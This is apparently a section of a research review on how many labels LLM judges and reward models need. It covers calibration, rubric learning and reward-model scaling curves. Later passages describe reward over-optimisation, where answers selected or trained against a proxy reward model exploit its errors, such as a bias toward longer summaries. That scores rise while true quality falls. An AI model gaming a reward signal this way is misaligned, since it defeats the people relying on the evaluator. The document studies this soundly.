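An interval over "five runs" usually covers variation from the training seed and the language model's sampling, while one calculated from the test items covers only variation from the test split. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language models, the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote.

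The intervals for AutoMetrics probably leave out variation from the choice of training labels, which matters most when there are few of them. MetaMetrics had intervals of ±0.02 or less on all five tasks, including travel plans, which had only 37 training examples. Its decision trees would be unlikely to give such similar results if each run used a new set of 37 plans, so the five runs in the main comparison most likely used the same training labels. If so, the ±0.08 for AutoMetrics on travel plans reflects randomness in generating and running the metrics, and a team that collected a different 37 ratings could see a larger change.

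The training seed has little effect on a reward model's overall score when there is plenty of data. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model five times on about 60,000 preference pairs, changing only the seed. The mean score on RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models scored from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.011 across the runs. When they repeated the training with the same seed, the standard deviation was still 0.004, because calculations on several processors vary slightly between runs. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), a standard reward model trained with three different seeds had accuracies of 74.32%, 74.88% and 74.55%.

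Scores in a single category can vary more than the overall score. In the RewardBench 2 category that tests how a model handles similarly good answers, Melikidze and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.072 between seeds. When they also reran the procedure that chooses which pairs to label, the standard deviation of the overall score was 0.025 for a method that chooses partly at random and 0.011 for one that doesn't. This is at most weak evidence that the choice of pairs matters more than the seed, because with only five runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. The preferences came from a language model, so these figures leave out disagreement between human raters.

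Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, looked at individual scores instead. They trained ten scoring layers on the same 50,000 or so pairs, on top of one frozen language model, and compared the layers' scores for the same answer. The variance was typically nearly 4, which is a standard deviation of about 2 points. The gap between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied, so the layers didn't differ merely by scoring all answers higher or lower. They may have differed partly because training stopped early, since simple layers like these should move towards the same solution if training continues. Still, two reward models can be equally accurate overall and make their mistakes on different answers.

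Random seeds can matter much more on small datasets. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports results for language models fine-tuned with five seeds on standard language-understanding tasks. On RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points (a variance of 18.22). These are classification tasks, but a team that fine-tunes a scoring model on a few hundred labels should expect similar variation.

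LLM judges add sampling noise of their own. At a setting that lets outputs vary, a judge in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) was 86% consistent with itself over repeated trials. This noise mostly averages out over a large test. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), consistency scores over 650 questions varied little across ten runs. The noise averages out less over 20 training labels, where a few odd scores can change which metric looks best.

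Rewording the prompt can reduce an evaluator's consistency more than running the same prompt again. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), consistency between judgements fell from a kappa of 0.89 to 0.24 when the researchers rephrased the instructions, while similar changes lowered the kappa for human raters by only about 0.1. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that running one prompt many times can't reveal this effect. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over several wordings reduces the variance from wording, just as repeated runs reduce sampling noise. But repeating an experiment with one language model gives no information about another.

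### What to ask of a learning curve

A reader should check how many training sets a study drew at each size, because some studies drew only one or two. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fine-tuned judges on 32 to 256 labelled pairs from each source, with a single run for each model and size, so a small rise or fall between sizes could be chance. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a robotics study, reports that its learning curve dips at 100 demonstrations, but that two seeds per size are too few to distinguish the dip from ordinary variation.

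The variation in results also depends on how much the training sets overlap. If researchers draw sets of 160 from a pool of 200 labelled items, any two sets share 128 items on average. Results at the right-hand end of the curve will then be similar, even if a new set of 160 labels would have given a different answer. A narrowing band can therefore make a plateau look more certain than it is.

The band around an accuracy curve can show either the standard deviation or the standard error. The standard deviation measures the spread between runs. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, measures the uncertainty in the mean and shrinks toward zero as researchers add runs. The accuracy curves in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) show the standard error over three seeds. With three runs, a band of one standard error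 on either side contains the true mean only about 58% of the time, assuming normally distributed results.

A reader needs the uncertainty of the mean to judge whether a curve has levelled off, but a team that will collect one set of labels and fit one evaluator needs to know how much individual runs vary. AutoMetrics reports a tau of 0.365 ± 0.08 on travel plans, where the ± gives a 95% interval for the mean of five runs. If Ryan and colleagues calculated it in the usual way for a small sample, the 95% range for one further run is √6 times as wide, from 0.17 to 0.56, even with the same 37 training labels.

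## How many labels does a judge need when its language model is left unchanged?

AutoMetrics uses the same labels for rubrics, calibration and prompt examples, so its learning curve can't show how many labels each use needs. Experiments that tested these uses separately used between 5 and 320 labels, and most measured something narrower than the point where agreement with people levels off.

### Learning a rubric from preference pairs

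*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method that turns preference pairs into a written rubric. It works through the pairs in batches of ten. For each pair, the language model Qwen3-32B takes both answers and the label, and writes criteria that explain why one answer was preferred. It then judges the pair using those criteria. If it picks the wrong answer, it revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.

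On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, the share of pairs judged correctly rose from 86.1% to 95.8% over nine rounds of revision. This test is lenient because the model knew which answer had won when it wrote the criteria, so a criterion could pass by describing one answer's peculiarities.

Many of the criteria overlap, so Auto-Rubric next picks a varied core set. It converts each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions, and looks for the set with the highest coding rate:

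C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

E holds the vectors of the n criteria in the set, and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. The determinant grows with the volume the vectors span, so it is larger when the criteria differ. With natural logarithms and vectors of length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80, and adding an unrelated one raises it to 1.10. A third unrelated criterion raises the rate to 1.27, but a third that repeats the first lowers it from 1.10 to 1.07, because n increases and the set covers nothing new.

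After the last batch, the method groups the remaining 60 or so criteria under five headings, such as factual accuracy and strict compliance with the user's requirements. This grouped list goes into the judge's prompt.

### Why Auto-Rubric stops at 70 pairs

Auto-Rubric stops after two batches in a row add too little to the coding rate. On HelpSteer3, the gain fell below zero in the sixth batch, so the process ended after the seventh, at 70 pairs, or about 1.5% of those available. Xie and colleagues conclude that a small set of principles governs human preferences and that the rest of the data mostly repeats them.

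However, the coding rate depends only on how much the criteria differ from each other, so the stopping rule doesn't test whether a longer rubric would improve agreement with people. A criterion that resembles an earlier one could still settle many close cases, and a completely new one could be useless. Xie and colleagues don't report a learning curve for accuracy, so 70 isn't a measured plateau.

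The coding rate also flattens because it has an upper limit that doesn't depend on preferences. With ε at 0.5 and vectors of length 1, it can never exceed 2, however many criteria there are. It reaches 1.68 with ten unrelated criteria and 1.94 with sixty. The gain from each new criterion would therefore shrink towards zero even if every pair gave the judge new information. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that ε controls when the gain turns negative, so a different setting could have stopped the process at a different number.

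Repeated runs give better evidence that 70 pairs are enough for Auto-Rubric. Xie and colleagues ran the whole process five times on different pairs and tested the rubrics on RewardBench 2. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, accuracy averaged 82.15%, and the standard deviation was 0.35 points. This small variation suggests that the method doesn't need more than 70 pairs, and it might have done as well with fewer.

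But the results might also be stable because the rubric hardly depends on the labels. Seventy choices between two answers contain at most 70 bits of information, about as much as nine characters of plain text. The rest of the rubric comes from the language model and the answers it was given. Xie and colleagues also learned rubrics from UltraFeedback, whose preferences came from GPT-4 instead of people. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, those rubrics averaged 84.4% over four benchmarks, compared with 84.6% for the rubrics learned from human preferences. If replacing people with GPT-4 makes so little difference, the rubrics probably describe general standards for a good answer that most language models have already learned.

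### What the 70 pairs added

This table shows the same judges' accuracy on RewardBench 2 with different prompts. The Arena-Hard prompt is hand-written and tells the judge to answer the question itself first, then compare the two answers for helpfulness, relevance and concision. A team can use it without collecting labels.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Five examples | Arena-Hard prompt | Rubric from 70 pairs |
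|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | – | – | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 73.1% | 74.1% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 72.6% | 78.9% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.6% | 75.2% | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.3% | 74.9% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.7% | 84.9% | 85.0% | 86.9% |

The rubric raised Qwen3-8B by 6.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the hand-written prompt. For Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the hand-written prompt did better than the rubric. The rubric looks stronger when averaged over all four benchmarks that Xie and colleagues used, where it beat the Arena-Hard prompt by 0.8 to 3.3 points for each of the six judges tested with both. So the 70 labels added about two points over good instructions.

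When Xie and colleagues picked rubric criteria at random instead of maximising the coding rate, Qwen3-32B still reached 79.1% and kept more than half of the full gain. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving the judge almost any sensible, explicit criteria.

The gains also varied a lot by category. With Qwen3-32B, the rubric added 25.5 points on questions with several equally good answers and 10.3 on safety, but only 0.6 on maths. A rubric can't make a judge better at calculating, even if it includes an instruction to check each step.

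The travel team needs to know what its own users like, which RewardBench 2 doesn't measure. Its maths questions, for instance, have correct answers. If the team's users hate early flights or want a free afternoon every second day, that information will have to come from the labels. Auto-Rubric's benchmarks don't test this, so 70 pairs may not be enough.

### Calibrating the judge's scores

Some judges rank outputs much as people do but use the rating scale differently. Suppose users rate five travel plans 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the judge rates them 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3. The judge puts the plans in the same order as the users but never gives a plan the same rating. Subtracting 1 from each of the judge's scores fixes this, and a team could find this correction from very few labels.

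Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, build a statistical model called Bridge on this idea. It starts from the probability that the judge gives to each possible rating. Some language models report these probabilities directly. For others, the researchers ask for 50 verdicts and count how often each rating comes up. Bridge condenses the probabilities into one number, z, which is higher when the judge likes the output more. For ratings from 1 to 5, the simplest version of the model is

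P(human rating ≤ k) = σ(α_k − z/β), for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. The four cutoffs, α₁ to α₄, mark where one human rating gives way to the next. Raising them all makes every predicted rating lower, which corrects a generous judge. β corrects a judge whose scores are too spread out or too bunched together. The human labels therefore have to determine five numbers. When the label is a win, a tie or a loss, there are two cutoffs, so they have to determine three.

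Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on two datasets. BigGen Bench has 2,780 model answers with human ratings from 1 to 5. The other is a sample of 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. They set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing and fitted Bridge on 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 labels, with ten random draws of each size. The training and test items came from the same dataset, so the test was in-distribution, but no BigGen Bench prompt appeared in both.

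Averaged over the six judges, the calibrated scores were consistently better than the raw ones on both datasets and on all three measures. These were accuracy, calibration error (how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies) and log-loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the rating a person actually chose. Maia Polo and colleagues don't name a number of labels at which the improvement stops. Standard statistical theory does predict how quickly it should fade, though. If a model has p parameters and a roughly correct form, estimating them from N labels adds about

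p / (2N)

to the log-loss on new items, compared with knowing the best values. The last row of this table is for a larger version of Bridge that adds 31 characteristics of the answer, such as its length.

| Numbers to estimate | 20 labels | 80 labels | 320 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (win, tie or loss) | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 5 (ratings from 1 to 5) | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.008 |
| 36 (ratings and 31 characteristics) | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

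For comparison, guessing evenly among five ratings has a log-loss of 1.61. With five numbers to estimate, going from 20 labels to 80 saves 0.094, and going from 80 to 320 saves only 0.023. This is why simple calibration settles early. (The approximation is poor for 36 numbers and 20 labels, where there are fewer labels than numbers to estimate.)

The theory also fits Maia Polo and colleagues' comparison of their model, Bridge, with ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities. On BigGen Bench, where logistic regression has about 20 numbers to estimate and Bridge has five, Bridge was clearly better. On Chatbot Arena, where logistic regression has about six and Bridge has three, their results were closer. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute Bridge's advantage to the sensible assumptions built into it. That is much the same explanation, because those assumptions are the reason Bridge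 has so few numbers to estimate.

### What calibration can't correct

Simple calibration can't change the judge's ranking of the travel plans as long as β is positive, because a plan with a higher z also has a higher predicted human rating. A team that measures agreement by applying Kendall's tau to these scores would therefore see a flat learning curve, even while the predicted ratings were getting much closer to the real ones. When the judge compares two answers, however, calibration can change some of its choices. If it favours whichever answer comes first, moving the cutoffs corrects this.

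The larger version of Bridge can also change the order of rated answers, because it adjusts for each answer's characteristics. With the full datasets, Maia Polo and colleagues found that all six judges rated longer answers lower than people did. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also gave creative and engaging answers too little credit. No single shift of the scale can correct these errors, because they affect some answers more than others.

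Finding such errors takes far more labels than calibrating the scale. Maia Polo and colleagues repeated their search for differences between people and judges on random fractions of the data. With a tenth of BigGen Bench, or roughly 280 ratings, they detected 14% of the differences that were statistically significant in the full dataset, and with half they detected 60%. On Chatbot Arena, they detected 8% with a tenth of the data (about 500 comparisons) and 46% with half. They would have missed some differences even with the full datasets, so these percentages may overstate the share of all differences they found.

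Correcting the errors brought only modest gains. Adding the characteristics lowered log-loss on both datasets but noticeably raised accuracy only on Chatbot Arena, and most of the total improvement came from simple calibration. A team with 80 labels should therefore calibrate the scale first. It could then add one characteristic it has good reason to suspect, such as length, because this requires estimating only one more number.

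*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) reports doubtful figures for what seems to be a precise label budget for calibration. Li weighted the votes of many judges by their estimated accuracy, combined them and calibrated the result with a three-parameter curve. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 answer pairs, the log-loss of 38 combined judges fell from 0.567 with 20 labels to 0.018 with 30. Each wrong verdict has a log-loss of at least 0.69, so an average of 0.018 means that under 3% of verdicts were wrong. Before calibration, the same combined judges were wrong 26% of the time. Rescaling one combined score shouldn't normally correct so many mistakes. It could if the correct answer always had the same code in the data, because the calibrator could then learn to predict that code and ignore the votes, but this is a guess.

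The sudden improvement at 30 labels looks suspicious too. With 20 labels, the three-parameter method and a one-parameter method have identical losses on all four of Li's benchmarks, so the software may have used the simpler method for both. Li attributes the drop in loss to the particular calibrator and warns against treating 30 as a universal threshold. Even if the numbers were right, the experiments wouldn't show how many labels a judge needs to match human ratings, because they measured log-loss against benchmark answers.

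### Examples in the prompt

Putting labelled examples in the prompt is the easiest use of labels, but the results so far are poor. Xie and colleagues gave each of six judges five preference pairs as examples. Average accuracy across four benchmarks fell by 1.0 to 2.5 points for five of the judges and rose by 0.9 points for GPT-4o. The largest drop on a single benchmark was on JudgeBench, where Qwen3-8B fell from 73.1% to 67.7%.

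Five examples may have been too few. Maia Polo and colleagues put up to 80 labelled examples in the prompt of GPT-4o-mini and found slight improvements over its raw scores, much smaller than those from calibration with the same labels. They tested only one model and one random split because long prompts are expensive. The two experiments are too small to show where the benefit of adding examples would level off, and newer models may make better use of long prompts.

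Still, examples may help less than calibration. Calibration uses all 80 labels to estimate the same few numbers. An example shows the judge which of two answers was better but not why, so the judge may copy the wrong feature. Auto-Rubric avoids part of this problem by having the model write a reason and check it. Examples may also make the judge less accurate when they don't resemble the items being judged. A pair of chat answers is unlikely to help a judge find a bug, for instance, and the benchmarks in the five-example test cover maths, code and safety as well as ordinary chat.

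### Choosing between prompts

Labels can also help a team choose between wordings of the judge's instructions, as AutoMetrics does with MIPROv2. How many labels the team needs depends on how much the wordings differ in their agreement with people.

Suppose a judge is equally accurate with each of ten prompt wordings, but switching between any two wordings changes whether it is right on 15% of pairs. As with the 30 useless metrics, luck alone will put the best-scoring wording above the average of the ten, by about 9 points with 20 labels, 5 points with 80 and 2 points with 320. A 5-point gain from an optimiser on 80 labels may therefore be due entirely to luck.

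Real prompts can differ by more than this. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-32B scored 74.3% with a hand-written prompt from MT-Bench and 83.2% with the Arena-Hard prompt. Eighty labels would usually be enough to identify the better one. But halving the gap between two prompts means a team needs about four times as many labels to tell them apart. Gains from prompt optimisation are therefore likely to come early, while the labels are ruling out bad prompts, and to slow sharply once only good prompts remain. An optimiser that keeps generating better prompts could go on improving for longer.

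### Seventy pairs against 26 million

Xie and colleagues compare their 70 pairs with the 26 million used to train Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model, and describe the difference as a roughly 370,000-fold reduction in data. Qwen3-8B with their rubric scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, and the reward model scored 78.2%.

The 2.7-point lead may come from a difference in how the scores were averaged. Xie and colleagues report an overall score of 82.3% for Qwen3-32B with the rubric, which matches an average over individual questions and so gives large categories more weight. The simple average of its six category scores is 79.4%. Published RewardBench 2 scores for reward models normally use the simple average, and Xie and colleagues appear to have taken the trained models' scores from earlier publications. If the simple average lowers Qwen3-8B's score by as much as it lowers Qwen3-32B's, the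 rubric-guided judge would score about 78.0%, level with the reward model. The judge also used more computation, because it reasoned through each question and took a majority vote over ten attempts.

Even if the two are level, matching a trained reward model with 70 pairs would be impressive, though the labels served very different purposes. Qwen3-8B could already reason about two answers and pick the better one. It scored 74.4% with a plain prompt, and the 70 pairs raised that to 80.9%. Training a reward model usually means replacing the language model's text output with a new layer that produces a score. That layer's scores are arbitrary at first, so the preference pairs have to train it to score at all, although the underlying model can already understand language. The Skywork developers used 26 million pairs, which may be far more than they needed to reach 78.2%.

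So the small number of labels depends on what Qwen3-8B learned in earlier training. Xie and colleagues partly accept this, calling their rubrics a "performance multiplier" and saying that the judge's underlying ability limits what the rubrics can achieve. Their broader conclusion, that human preferences can be compressed into a short text, is harder to support, because a short text such as "Check factual accuracy" can be enough when the judge has already learned most of what it needs to apply it, including the facts.

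Llama-3.1-8B is about the same size as Qwen3-8B but had weaker earlier training, and the same rubric raised its accuracy only from 43.8% to 45.4%. Another Skywork reward model in the same comparison, built on Llama-3.1-8B and, judging by its name, trained on 40 million pairs, scored 86.5%. The difference in averaging is far too small to explain this 41-point gap. Using 70 pairs can work about as well as training on millions if the language model is already a good judge, but it barely helped Llama-3.1-8B.

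## How many comparisons does a trained reward model need?

A new reward model has to learn to score answers from scratch, so it needs far more comparisons than the 70 pairs Auto-Rubric used. Researchers have plotted learning curves for reward models from 600 comparisons up to 15 million, and most of the curves were still rising at the largest number tested.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Most reward models learn from a formula based on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If r_w is the score of the output the person preferred and r_l is the score of the other, the loss for that pair is

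loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ is the same function that Bridge uses to turn a number into a probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. When both outputs have the same score, the loss is 0.69, which is what a coin flip would get. If the preferred output leads by 2 points, the model gives an 88% chance to the choice the person made, and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes are expensive.

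In a model with about 7 billion parameters, the new layer that produces the score typically has around 4,000 weights, compared with five numbers in the simplest version of Bridge. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started this layer's weights at random values. Training usually also changes the billions of weights in the rest of the model.

The formula for uncorrelated metrics, R² / √(R² + p/N), gives a rough estimate of how agreement grows with the number of labels, N. With 4,000 inputs (p) and a best possible correlation of 0.5 (R), the fitted score would correlate with human ratings at 0.04 after 80 labels, 0.17 after 2,000 and 0.37 after 20,000. A plateau at 80 labels would therefore be very surprising, even though real reward models should learn faster than this because the 4,000 inputs overlap heavily and the useful information probably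 lies in relatively few combinations of them.

### The first learning curves

Stiennon and colleagues hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Each doubling of the comparisons raised accuracy on held-out labels by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons added about 3.3 points. When trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was approaching the accuracy of a single human.

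A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained reward models to judge answers a language model had researched on the web. They collected about 21,500 comparisons, trained the final reward models on 16,000 and kept the rest for evaluation. Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.8 points to the reward models' accuracy.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, went further and fitted a formula. They worked at Anthropic, where crowdworkers chatted with a language model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. For a reward model with P parameters and D comparisons, they found

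accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

A model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons should therefore reach 72%. Bai and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling the comparisons adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about 1.0 point, and going from 1,000 to 80,000 adds 6.6 points. With base 10, the same steps add only 0.45 and 2.9 points. They probably mean the natural logarithm, because it is the usual convention in machine learning and gives a result close to Stiennon and colleagues' 1.1 points. The table uses the natural logarithm.

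| Study | What people compared | Most comparisons used for training | Gain from doubling the comparisons | Gain from doubling the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,000 | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Nakano and colleagues | Researched answers to questions | 16,000 | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Bai and colleagues | Helpfulness of chat replies | About 90,000 | 1.0 point | 0.5 points |

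The smallest dataset shows the largest gain per doubling. A curve that levels off would produce this pattern because it rises fastest at the start, but the three tasks are too different for the table to show whether the gains follow such a curve. The studies also differ on whether doubling the data or doubling the model's size helps more.

Bai and colleagues' curve omits the first stage of learning. They had already trained their models on comparisons made from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, so the models could score text to some extent before training on any of the crowdworkers' choices. They also recorded accuracy during a single pass through the data. This takes much less compute than training a separate model on each amount of data, but it gives only one run for each model.

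When they trained on Stiennon and colleagues' summaries instead, the curves changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and no simple formula fitted them. "One point per doubling" therefore describes some early results but isn't a reliable guide for a different dataset.

### Why this kind of curve has no plateau

In Bai and colleagues' formula, the predicted accuracy of a model of fixed size rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so it has no upper limit. If the logarithm is natural, adding one comparison to the N a team already has raises accuracy by about 1.5/N percentage points.

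| Comparisons so far | Gain from the next 1,000 | Comparisons needed for one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.04 points | 950 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 points | 9,500 |
| 80,000 | 0.02 points | 76,000 |

Doubling a set of 80,000 comparisons would still add a full point, but a team that tested its model after every thousand new comparisons would conclude that the model had stopped improving. Each thousand would add only 0.02 points, a gain that no realistic test set can detect.

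For a curve like this, the sensible place to stop depends on what a point of accuracy is worth. If it is worth v and a comparison costs c, the next comparison pays for itself as long as 1.5v/N is greater than c, so the team should stop at

N = 1.5 × v/c

If comparisons cost $1 each, a team that values a point at $10,000 should stop at 15,000 comparisons, while a team on the same curve that values a point at $100,000 should stop at 150,000. This partly explains why a small product team and an AI company can give such different answers about how many labels are enough.

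The formula doesn't show where accuracy must stop rising. It predicts 80% accuracy at about 17 million comparisons, far outside the range of the data it is based on. The rate at which two people agree doesn't set the limit either. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, less often than the largest reward model did, presumably because the model had learned the crowdworkers' typical choices.

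### Millions of pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of which passed a selection process. Its eight reward models range from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average across seven benchmarks, and the largest ranked first among open reward models on all seven.

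If Bai and colleagues' slope continued to hold, going from 80,000 to 26 million comparisons would add about 8.7 points, which could make up for a much smaller model. Skywork's result doesn't show that it held, because the developers also improved how they selected pairs, and the newer models may have started from better language models. The 26 million figure also isn't a count of human labels. People supervised the quality of the data, and LLM judges following their guidance did the work at scale, so there were presumably far fewer human judgements.

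Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, varied the amount of data directly. To avoid paying people for labels, they used votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each question, they drew two answers with different vote totals and treated the more popular one as preferred. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the resulting 15 million or so pairs and measured the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve test sets. The effect of more data depended on the kind of test.

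On tests containing answers with planted errors, or well-written answers to the wrong question, the loss kept falling as a power law at every model size. On objective tests, where an answer to a maths or coding question is either right or wrong, the larger models improved on more of the tests, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all. On subjective tests, which use the preferences of people or of an AI system, there was no trend.

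The subjective tests matter most here because they come closest to measuring agreement with people, but 15 million votes seem not to have improved scores on them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to style. As the data grew, their models' scores depended less on length and presentation, while some of the subjective tests favor longer and richer answers. A model could therefore get better at judging content without scoring higher on those tests.

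The flat result also leaves open whether 15 million comparisons by chatbot users would help. The subjective tests were out-of-distribution, because the training votes came from StackExchange users judging answers in a professional forum. In a smaller experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs agreed with Chatbot Arena users 62.8% of the time, compared with 62.9% when all 800,000 pairs came from the mathematics forum. Apparently a model can learn something general about good answers from votes on maths questions, and including other subjects doesn't bring it closer to chatbot users' preferences. The choice of measure may matter too, because loss can stay flat while accuracy rises if the model makes fewer mistakes but is more confident in those that remain.

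In the run with the largest model, the training loss fell suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs, a drop that a team stopping at 10 million would have missed. Wang and colleagues used each pair only once, so this loss measures performance on pairs the model hadn't seen. They interpret the drop as the model learning a better way to represent preferences. But it happened in one run and coincided with a spike in the size of the weight updates, so it could be an accident of training.

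Training on votes first made later training on human labels more effective, which is the more useful finding for a team with few labels of its own. Wang and colleagues continued training their models on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 samples. Starting from the vote-trained model improved results by more than 5% on many important parts of the benchmarks. The benefit was greatest with the least human data, exceeding 10% on some parts. The number of comparisons a reward model needs from a team's own users therefore depends on what the model has already learned from other people's comparisons.

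### Agreement on ordinary outputs and on the best ones

A travel team that only wants to rank finished plans can judge a reward model by how well it agrees with people on held-out plans. But developers often use a reward model to improve another model. They may generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n, or use reinforcement learning to train the model to produce answers that score well. Both methods favor high-scoring answers, including those the reward model scored too high by mistake.

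Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. The model would order 75% of pairs correctly, about as well as the models above. Answers that score 2 points above average would, on average, be only 1 point above average in true quality, so half the apparent gain from selecting high-scoring answers would be error.

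In this simple model, optimising harder still improves the answers, but by less than their scores rise. Stiennon and colleagues, however, found that light optimisation against an early version of their reward model improved the summaries, while heavier optimisation made them worse. Eventually, the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less. Its agreement with people on held-out pairs didn't reveal this problem, because those pairs didn't include the strange summaries that heavy optimisation produced.

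Their final reward model was biased towards longer summaries, so a model trained against it could gain by writing longer ones. When people edited a summary to improve it and made it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did so only 62.6% of the time.

Bai and colleagues also found that their reward models were less accurate when both replies had high scores. Such replies are harder to tell apart, and the training data contains fewer pairs of them. Best-of-n relies on these comparisons, so labels for the best outputs could still help after agreement on ordinary pairs has levelled off. A team that plans to optimise against its evaluator should measure agreement on the best outputs separately.

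### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Measuring the damage from optimising against a reward model takes a huge number of human judgements, because researchers have to collect new ones at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher in each pair. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the rest. Then they optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

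The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, it followed

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally produce. It is 0 for n = 1 and about 2.4 for n = 1,000. α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The best stopping point is d = α/(2β), after which the answers get worse. Proxies trained on more comparisons had better gold scores and lost less to over-optimisation, although α and β didn't change consistently with the amount of data.

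Gao and colleagues also found that proxies of every size did hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and that all of them improved with more data above that number. The gold scores after optimisation showed the same threshold. Because best-of-n depends only on the order of the proxy's scores, this means that proxies trained on too few comparisons were ranking answers badly. The loss alone would be weak evidence of this, because a model that ranks answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores also has a loss close to 0.69, the value for chance.

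A small dataset also means fewer training steps, which could have caused the threshold. To check, Gao and colleagues trained on the same data four times instead of once, and the gold score didn't change. Using four times as much distinct data raised the score substantially, so the proxies had been short of distinct comparisons.

Even so, 2,000 comparisons isn't a general minimum. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and came from the old GPT-3 family. Larger proxies didn't need many fewer comparisons than small ones to cross the threshold, but Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their set-up. The labels were also perfectly consistent, which human labels never are, so the proxies might have needed more than 2,000 human labels. Preference training on forum data, as in Bai and colleagues' and Wang and colleagues'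 work, should reduce the number needed.

### From 600 comparisons to 300,000

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the best achievable gold score grows with the number of comparisons, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score.

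They call this a "real-world annotation setup", but a 70-billion-parameter reward model, not people, supplied all the preferences. They leave human preferences to future work. They also measured how good the selected answers were, so their curves don't show agreement directly.

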